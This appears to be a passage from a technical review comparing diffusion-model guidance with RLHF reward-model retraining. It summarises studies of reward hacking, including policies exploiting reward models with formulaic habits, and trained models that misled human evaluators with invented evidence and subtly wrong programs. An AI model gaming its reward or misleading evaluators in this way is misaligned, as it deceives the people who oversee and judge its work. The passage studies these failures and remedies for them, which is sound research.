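Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, give the clearest example of a policy exploiting a reward model again after developers retrained it. They trained a 35-billion-parameter language model to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient, using a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. To measure quality separately from the reward model, they used MindEval, a benchmark in which one AI plays the patient and another rates the whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria.

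Over 200 training steps, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score rose and then fell. Training a model to write short stories produced the same pattern, using a public reward model and a creative writing benchmark scored out of 100.

| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 |
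| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 |

By the end, the counselling policy began about 60% of its replies with "Okay". Almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. About half of the fall in the counselling score came from the criterion for repetitive and formulaic language. Scores on the other four criteria also fell, but by much less. Ratings of the same counselling conversations by two other AI judges showed the same rise and fall.

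The rows with penalties show the researchers' remedy, Dynalize. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one habit at a time to a list, such as asking several questions at once. A second language model checks every reply against the list, and the policy receives

reward model's score − 0.5 · (number of listed habits in the reply)

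The system drops a habit from the list when the policy stops showing it. The reward model itself does not change.

Baldo and colleagues then tested whether the reward model could learn to prefer replies without the listed habits. They built about 15,000 new pairs from counselling replies written during training. The preferred reply in each pair showed none of the habits and scored above the 75th percentile on the original reward model. The rejected reply answered the same prompt but showed at least one habit. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original comparisons, trained a new reward model, and trained a policy against it.

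The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward score kept climbing. Adding 50% more data had barely changed the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, from 78.48% to 78.61%. That accuracy measure could not detect whatever made the reward model exploitable, before or after retraining.

Dynalize listed 15 habits when the researchers ran it with the new reward model, and they describe these as mostly different from the original 20. One was replying with only a word or two, such as "Night." Many of the original habits involved padding, so the new pairs may have taught the reward model to favour short replies too strongly.

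However, about six of the 15 closely match habits in the original list, including asking several questions at once and restating the patient's words before asking a question. The prompt for the language model that looks for habits gives asking several questions at once as a typical example, which may be why the model found that habit again. The researchers do not report how common the old habits were under the new reward model, so retraining could have made them rarer without removing them.

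The experiment is a warning about one kind of retraining, and it has several limits:

- The researchers retrained the reward model once and then froze it for a whole new run. This is similar to the Atari test in which a new agent exploited a frozen reward model, except that here the new policy started from the same language model as the old one.
- No psychologist compared the new pairs. The labels came from an AI judge's verdicts and the original reward model's scores. If that reward model favoured a bad habit that Dynalize had not yet listed, replies with that habit could end up as preferred examples.
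- There was no comparison with 15,000 extra pairs labelled by people, and the researchers do not say whether quality peaked earlier or later than before.

They also changed the reward model's input in another counselling run. The policy wrote up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient, so the input included the policy's earlier replies and the reward model might have penalised repetition. The benchmark score still peaked and then fell.

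### Updating the reward model at every step

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) report a much better result from retraining. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model to train small language models to solve mathematics problems. The reward model takes the question, the correct final answer and the language model's solution as input, and estimates whether the solution is right.

In each training step, the policy first writes 16 solutions to each problem and is trained on the reward model's scores. Then the reward model is trained on one new pair of solutions per problem. The good solution is one of the policy's 16 that a conventional program has checked against the correct answer and found correct. The bad solution is a copy of it that a language model has rewritten to reach a wrong answer. If none of the 16 is correct, the reward model isn't trained on that problem in that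 step.

In a separate test, 96% of the solutions the program accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct ones. It often rejected the others because it could not read an answer in an unusual format. The program is therefore a good source of positive examples, but it is less reliable for confirming that a rewritten solution is wrong, since 28% of the solutions it rejected in that test were correct. Still, most solutions rewritten to be wrong probably are wrong.

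The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Checking program alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(The paper gives 38.91% for the frozen reward model with Qwen2.5, but the five scores it lists average 29.2%.)

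With the frozen reward model, accuracy on one benchmark collapsed at around step 120, just as the average reward jumped to nearly the maximum of 1. With the updated reward model, the average reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving until training ended. The frozen reward model was therefore exploited sooner, measured in training steps, which is consistent with the claim.

But updating the reward model both changed how well it matched the policy and gave it new labels at every step from a source that was nearly always right about correct solutions. The checking program alone did almost as well, within about half a point for both language models. Much of the benefit may have come from the program's information, regardless of which policy wrote the solutions. A fairer comparison would give the frozen reward model the same number of program-checked pairs before training began.

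All the negative examples were rewritten copies of correct solutions, not bad solutions that had fooled the reward model, so the updates also did not work by teaching it to score the policy's exploits lower. They may have helped by keeping the reward model accurate on the policy's current style, or by changing its errors before the policy could learn to rely on them.

Accuracy on held-out solutions stayed close to 89.7% throughout training. Retraining hardly changed held-out accuracy in either this experiment or the counselling one, yet only one of the two reward models resisted exploitation.

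### Timing and the source of labels

The two experiments differ in how often the reward model changed. Hong and colleagues updated theirs at every step, so the policy had little time to exploit a particular error. Baldo and colleagues' new reward model stayed fixed for a whole run, and its training pairs could cover only behaviors that the previous policy had already developed.

Dynalize is further evidence that timing matters. It used the same kind of AI judgements as the retrained reward model but applied them throughout training, adding new habits as they appeared, and the benchmark score held up much better. Timing may not explain the whole improvement, though, because Dynalize subtracts a fixed penalty for every listed habit, while a reward model has to learn from examples how much each habit matters and may get this wrong.

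The labels also differed in how much they depended on the reward model. The checking program in *Cooper* compares each solution with a known answer, so it does not share the reward model's errors, whereas the counselling pairs depended partly on the reward model they were meant to correct. Checking is also easier in mathematics, because a counselling reply has no correct answer to compare it with, and a policy can make it worse in many small ways that no single rule would catch.

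*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys other methods that update the scorer along with the policy. In one, OAIF, a language model labels the current policy's answers. In self-rewarding methods, the policy judges its own answers. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and scorer trained this closely together can settle on shared mistakes unless some information comes from outside the two. They cite experiments with URPO, in which rewards generated entirely by the model often failed to produce a reliable judge, and conclude that human preference data is still necessary.

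Some methods, however, do not need fresh human labels in each round. Wang and colleagues also describe APO, which treats training as a contest where the reward model repeatedly adapts to the policy's latest answers. Frequent updates and independent labels could therefore each help on their own, but *Cooper* used both and the retrained counselling model used neither, so comparing the two cannot separate their effects.

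Bai and colleagues' results fall between the two. People labelled the new comparisons, but each preference model stayed frozen while a policy trained against it. Retraining produced better policies, but the preference model still overestimated their quality. These results do not contradict the counselling experiment, because retraining can raise the quality a policy reaches without preventing a later decline.

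Two further experiments would help separate the explanations. One would train Baldo and colleagues' reward model on psychologists' comparisons of the old policy's replies and then freeze it, which would change only the source of the labels. The other would give the reward model in *Cooper* the same program-checked pairs in a few large batches instead of at every step, which would mainly change the timing.

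## Where the comparison between guidance and RLHF breaks

In both guidance and RLHF, an optimizer searches for high scores, and the scorer has to rate inputs that its original training data did not cover. Training a classifier on noisy images and retraining a reward model on a policy's answers both bring the training data closer to those inputs. Some scorers are used in both settings. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes how developers use image reward models to steer individual denoising steps, and as the reward in reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

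On paper, the two methods can aim for the same outputs. He and colleagues give the formula for the policy that best trades off reward against a KL penalty of strength β:

p*(x) = (1/Z) · π_ref(x) · exp( R(x)/β )

Here π_ref is the reference model and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Guidance targets p(x_0) · exp(−loss(x_0)), which is the same formula if the loss is −R/β. A guidance weight of s therefore corresponds to a KL penalty of strength 1/s. The two settings differ in how the optimizer approaches this target and in how to make a scorer's training data resemble the inputs it scores.

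### Where the unfamiliar inputs come from

Developers fix the noise schedule before they train a classifier, so they know exactly how much noise each step involves and can make as many noisy training images as they like. Replacing the classifier doesn't change the schedule.

How a policy shifts during reinforcement learning depends on the reward model. By the formula above, two answers that were equally likely before training have probabilities in the ratio exp((R_1 − R_2)/β) afterwards. Suppose the answers are equally good, but the reward model overrates one of them by two points. With β = 0.5, the policy will write that answer about 55 times as often as the other. Reinforcement learning therefore moves the policy towards answers the reward model overrates. Developers can't collect the right training answers in advance, because they don't yet know which of the reward model's errors the policy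 will exploit.

Noise is added regardless of the classifier's scores. It makes a clean-trained classifier unreliable, but it does not tend to produce images that the classifier overrates. This helps explain why guiding with such a classifier on x_t mostly failed to steer the samples. That failure is poor evidence about reward models, because the optimizer chooses their unfamiliar inputs for high scores. Retraining also adds examples that the old reward model overrated to the training data, which adding noise cannot do. The contrast is weaker for optimization drift in guided sampling, because that drift depends on the scorer.

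Developers can also check for problems caused by the shift more easily in guidance than in RLHF, because they can test a classifier on noised photographs at any time. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that overoptimization in RLHF is hard to detect during training without labelled examples from the region the policy is exploring.

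### Who supplies the labels

A photograph keeps its label when developers add noise to it, but someone has to judge each new answer from a policy before it has a label. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review, calls repeated rounds of annotation effective but expensive and time-consuming. According to Casper and colleagues, developers who collect new labels too often waste information in the ones they have, while those who wait too long let the policy reach answers that the reward model scores unreliably.

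The new labels may also be wrong, and the policy can make them less accurate. A reward model learns what people approve of, so a policy can gain reward by making bad answers look good. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with human evaluators.

One language model was trained to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. The first model's rewards came from either a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments or a general one trained on chatbot preferences. The second model earned its reward when a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, so no learned scorer was involved. Those tests imitated the quick checks that evaluators tended to make. People then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each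 question or ten for each program.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before → after | Evaluators' error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

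Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. The trained models cited invented evidence more convincingly, and wrote wrong programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests. Rewarding correctness itself made the models more accurate, and they misled people far less often, so the flawed reward caused at least part of the problem.

In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. A reward model retrained on their verdicts would be trained on the kind of answers the policy now writes, but most of the labels would be wrong. Wen and colleagues did not retrain a reward model this way, so this is an inference from their results.

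Later evidence weakens those results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the setup unrealistic and prone to reward hacking. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to fewer than 500 for the policy, which often removed the text needed to answer correctly. The code gave the reward model no passage at all, so it could not check whether an answer was right.

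Chandna and colleagues repaired the experiment that used the general reward model, and correctness then rose with the reward. But they also switched to a newer language model that could read the whole passage, and let it reason before answering. When they kept the newer model but removed the passages again, correctness was much lower but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text does not fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or repair the other two experiments. One defence of the original design is that people in a hurry can't check a long passage either. The original study still shows what can happen when neither the policy nor the scorer has the facts, but it does not establish how often ordinary RLHF teaches a model to mislead.

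If a policy exploits a reward model that was retrained on human labels, the cause may be that its answers are still unlike the training data, or that people mislabelled answers the model was trained on. Noise-aware training avoids this ambiguity, and so do experiments with a gold reward model, whose scores are correct by definition. The gold-reward experiments therefore give a cleaner test of whether unfamiliar inputs lead to earlier exploitation, but they probably overstate what retraining on human labels can achieve.

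### What the scorer estimates

RLHF is a better test than guidance of whether learned scorers are exploited sooner on inputs unlike their training data. Training a guidance classifier on noisy images also changes the quantity it estimates, and that change alone could improve the generated images.

A retrained reward model still estimates which of two finished answers a person would prefer. If developers keep the number of comparisons fixed and only change which policy wrote the answers, a change of target can't explain the improvement. (Reward models that score unfinished text are an exception, because training them on openings does change what they estimate.)

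Exploitation can also start early because the target leaves out part of what makes an image good. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) compares preference models with verifiable rewards, which check an image for a specific property. Reward hacking was typically more severe with verifiable rewards and could begin very early in training. Backgrounds disappeared and the same structures recurred. Optimizing several rewards together delayed the problem but did not eliminate it.

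Adding a second reward can delay exploitation without changing the first reward's training data, because the combined score covers more of what people want. An early peak may therefore reflect a narrow target, even if every image resembles the scorer's training data.

### What holds the generator back

In guided sampling, each time the scorer adjusts the image, the diffusion model takes another denoising step, which tends to move the image back towards ordinary pictures. The diffusion model's parameters don't change, so a bad adjustment spoils only the image being sampled.

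Reinforcement learning changes the generator, so an exploit that earns a high reward becomes more common, and later updates build on it. The KL penalty is the usual way to limit this. Casper and colleagues note that language models trained without it often learn to produce nonsensical text.

The formula for p* shows roughly how much the penalty can prevent. A lead of r points in reward makes up for an answer being exp(r/β) times rarer under the reference model. With β = 0.1, a one-point overestimate offsets a factor of about 22,000. Guidance at a weight of 10 has the same trade-off in theory, but the sampler has to reach a rare, high-scoring sample through many small steps, with the denoiser acting after each one. RLHF can raise the probability of any answer the policy has sampled, however odd.

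He and colleagues argue that the penalty can also come to dominate training as the policy improves, and *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports that it slows the growth of the reward. A peak that comes after more training steps could therefore result from a stronger penalty, even if the scorer is no better.

The denoiser can hide a scorer's faults. The ResNet trained on clean photographs guided a diffusion model to good images, but the diffusion model made them realistic. This doesn't show that a policy could safely train against a reward model whose inputs were equally unlike its training data, since nothing would correct the policy's answers after each update.

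### Gradients and scores

Guidance follows the scorer's gradient, whereas an RLHF algorithm usually receives only a score for each finished answer. Guidance can therefore move directly toward an error in the scorer that no earlier sample has reached. With only scores, an RLHF algorithm has to sample an answer that benefits from the error before it can exploit it.

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) treats reward hacking in diffusion training as an adversarial attack and proposes using gradients from a reward model made robust to small changes in its inputs and weights. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) states that backpropagating through the reward model makes reward hacking worse.

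The difference is not simply between images and text, because methods for image models also differ from one another. *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024), a practical handbook, sorts methods for fine-tuning diffusion models on a reward into those that use the reward's gradient and those that don't. In the earlier comparison on FLUX.1-dev, which tested both kinds with the same scorer, image quality collapsed only under the methods that used the gradient.

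Guidance can therefore follow a misleading gradient that an RLHF policy might never encounter. The RLHF optimizer never uses the reward model's gradient, so if noise-aware training helps guidance by smoothing the gradient, we can infer little from that about retraining a reward model.

### When retraining changes its own data

Developers can train a noise-aware classifier once and use it without retraining it. Retraining a reward model creates a loop, because the reward model shapes the policy, which then generates the next set of training answers. Casper and colleagues call the result "auto-induced distributional shift". Features that the reward model scores too high become more common in the data, and features that it scores too low disappear. Errors can accumulate and become hard to correct once the policy stops producing varied answers.

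Suppose a policy starts out using a formal and an informal style equally often, and the two are equally good, but the reward model scores the formal one a point too high. With β = 0.2, the best policy for that reward model uses the formal style about 148 times as often as the informal one. Training to that policy would reduce the number of random pairs with one answer in each style from about 500 in every 1,000 to about 13. Only those 13 comparisons could reveal the error, and a few careless judgements among them could hide it.

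In the straight-line example, refitting worked well partly because the policy's answers always had the same spread. If the spread had shrunk to almost nothing, the developers would have been fitting a line to nearly identical points, and small errors in the labels could have tilted the line either way. This may also be what went wrong for the language model policies that continued from round to round.

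A failure in a later round is therefore weak evidence against training on familiar inputs. The reward model may be well trained on the policy's current answers and still have learned nothing about the better answers that the policy no longer produces.

### The nearest equivalent in diffusion

To copy iterated RLHF more closely, developers would guide a diffusion model with a classifier, collect the images and their noisy states, retrain the classifier on them and guide the model again. A control classifier would be retrained on the same number of extra labelled photographs, unaltered by guidance. Both classifiers would already be trained on noisy images, so the comparison would isolate the effect of optimization drift. However, the labels would no longer come automatically, because an image guided toward "horse" might not show a horse and someone would have to check it.

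Discriminator guidance comes partway. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Refining Generative Process with Discriminator Guidance in Score-based Diffusion Models*, generated images with a frozen diffusion model, added noise to these and to real photographs, and trained a discriminator to tell them apart at every noise level. If d is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x_t came from a real photograph, the sampler adds

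w · ∇ log [ d / (1 − d) ]

to the diffusion model's own gradient, where w is the guidance weight. With a perfect discriminator and w = 1, this term exactly corrects the diffusion model's error. The labels cost nothing, because developers know which images they generated.

On CIFAR-10, the method improved FID from 2.03 to 1.77. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, it improved the FID of DiT from 2.27 to 1.83 and raised recall from 0.57 to 0.64. Precision fell from 0.83 to 0.78, but this also brought the generated images closer to real validation photographs, which scored 0.75.

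Kim and colleagues trained the discriminator once, on images made without guidance, so the method corresponds to the first round of iterated RLHF. Once guidance begins, the sampler produces states that the discriminator did not train on. They found that the discriminator gave guided states ratings close to those it gave noised photographs. This could happen because guidance corrected the samples or because it fooled the discriminator. The better FID favours correction, though it doesn't rule out some exploitation.

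Their analysis also predicts a best weight without any exploitation. With a perfect discriminator, the guided density at each noise level is proportional to

p_real^w · p_generated^(1 − w)

where p_real and p_generated are the densities of noised real and generated images. This equals the real density at w = 1. Above 1, the exponent on p_generated turns negative, and the sampler starts to avoid images that the diffusion model makes easily, even if they are realistic. A decline at high weights would therefore not show that the discriminator had failed.

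Training on the generator's own samples also doesn't guarantee a good gradient. *Improving Discriminator Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec et al., 2025) proves that a discriminator can have an arbitrarily low classification loss while its guidance leaves the samples arbitrarily far from the real distribution. This happens because, as with the noise-aware classifiers described earlier, ripples too small to affect the loss can still distort the gradient.

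They also proved, for one-dimensional data, that overfitting makes this worse when real and generated samples overlap. To separate two nearly identical images with confidence, the discriminator has to change its output abruptly between them. Retraining it on guided samples could therefore make its guidance worse, because successful guidance makes those samples harder to distinguish from real images.

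Verine and colleagues added a term to the loss that trains the gradient directly. FID on CIFAR-10 was 1.96 without guidance, 1.94 with an ordinary discriminator and 1.91 with theirs. On sets of human and animal faces, their discriminator lowered FID by 0.01 and 0.03 compared with the ordinary one. The theory shows that an accurate discriminator doesn't guarantee good guidance, but these improvements are too small to suggest that this problem hurt those models much.

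### Image reward models that change during training

More recent work on images does update the scorer while the generator trains, usually with reinforcement learning instead of guidance. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 against PickScore, a reward model for human preferences. They compared PickScore's average score for the generated images with its average for a set of high-quality reference images. Whenever the generated images scored higher, the researchers took this as a sign of reward hacking and retrained PickScore to give the reference images higher scores and the generated images lower ones.

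Human evaluators preferred the result in 70.0% of comparisons with Flow-GRPO, which trained the same generator against a fixed reward. The abstract reports this figure for image quality, but the introduction reports it for aesthetics. This human preference is encouraging evidence for updating image reward models.

But the update changes PickScore's training objective as well as its input distribution. PickScore originally learned to predict which image people prefer, whereas the retraining teaches it to recognize reference images from another generator, Qwen-Image. No one judges the new samples, so a generated image counts as a bad example even if it is better than the reference. The generator also benefits indirectly from Qwen-Image's strengths. A frozen reward model trained beforehand on the same references would be a fairer baseline than the original PickScore.

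*CoRe* (2026) applies a similar idea to video. With a fixed reward model, the gap between the average scores of generated and real videos grew during training, but it stayed near zero when the reward model was trained alongside the generator. The paper cautions that a generated video can match a real one's reward without matching its quality, especially if the reward model can't tell them apart well. A gap near zero therefore doesn't establish that the generated videos are as good as real ones, and the similar ratings in discriminator guidance are ambiguous for the same reason.

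The feedback loop also needed stabilizing. *CoRe* updates the reward model five to ten times for each generator update, so that the generator always trains against a recently updated reward model. It also adds a separate term that keeps the generator close to real data. Any gain over a fixed reward may therefore come partly from this term as well as from updating the reward model.

*AdaGen* (2026), which trains a policy to control image generation, also replaces a fixed reward with a discriminator that learns during training, because the policy tended to overfit fixed rewards. *FinPercep-RM* (2025) changes reward models in stages while training a system that sharpens low-resolution images. The generator starts with a simple, stable reward and moves on to more sensitive ones, so the scorer's difficulty also changes during training.

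Another remedy is to penalize known faults separately, without changing the main scorer. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that combining several rewards only partly prevented reward hacking, and that exploits of many different reward models shared visual artefacts. Adding a small reward model, trained on a curated set of examples to penalize these artefacts, made the images more realistic. Labels for a known fault can evidently help even when the main reward model isn't retrained on the generator's latest samples.

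These methods resemble iterated RLHF in their timing, but several of them score whether an image looks real instead of whether people prefer it. They therefore have the same problem as noise-aware classifiers, which is that what the scorer estimates changes along with its inputs.

| Point of difference | Guidance with a noise-aware scorer | RLHF with a retrained reward model | Risk in comparing them |
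|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the shift | Noise schedule, known in advance | The reward model's own high scores | Noise may do less harm than errors the optimizer selects |
| Labels | Carried over from clean images | New judgements, which may be wrong | Bad labels can look like a failure of retraining |
| Quantity estimated | Changes | Stays the same | Gains in guidance may not come from familiar inputs |
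| Restraint | Frozen denoiser at every step | KL penalty on a changing policy | The denoiser can hide a scorer's faults |
| Access to the scorer | Gradient | Usually scores only | Guidance can expose faults that RLHF never finds |
| Feedback | None if trained once | Each round shapes the next round's data | Retraining can fail even on familiar answers |
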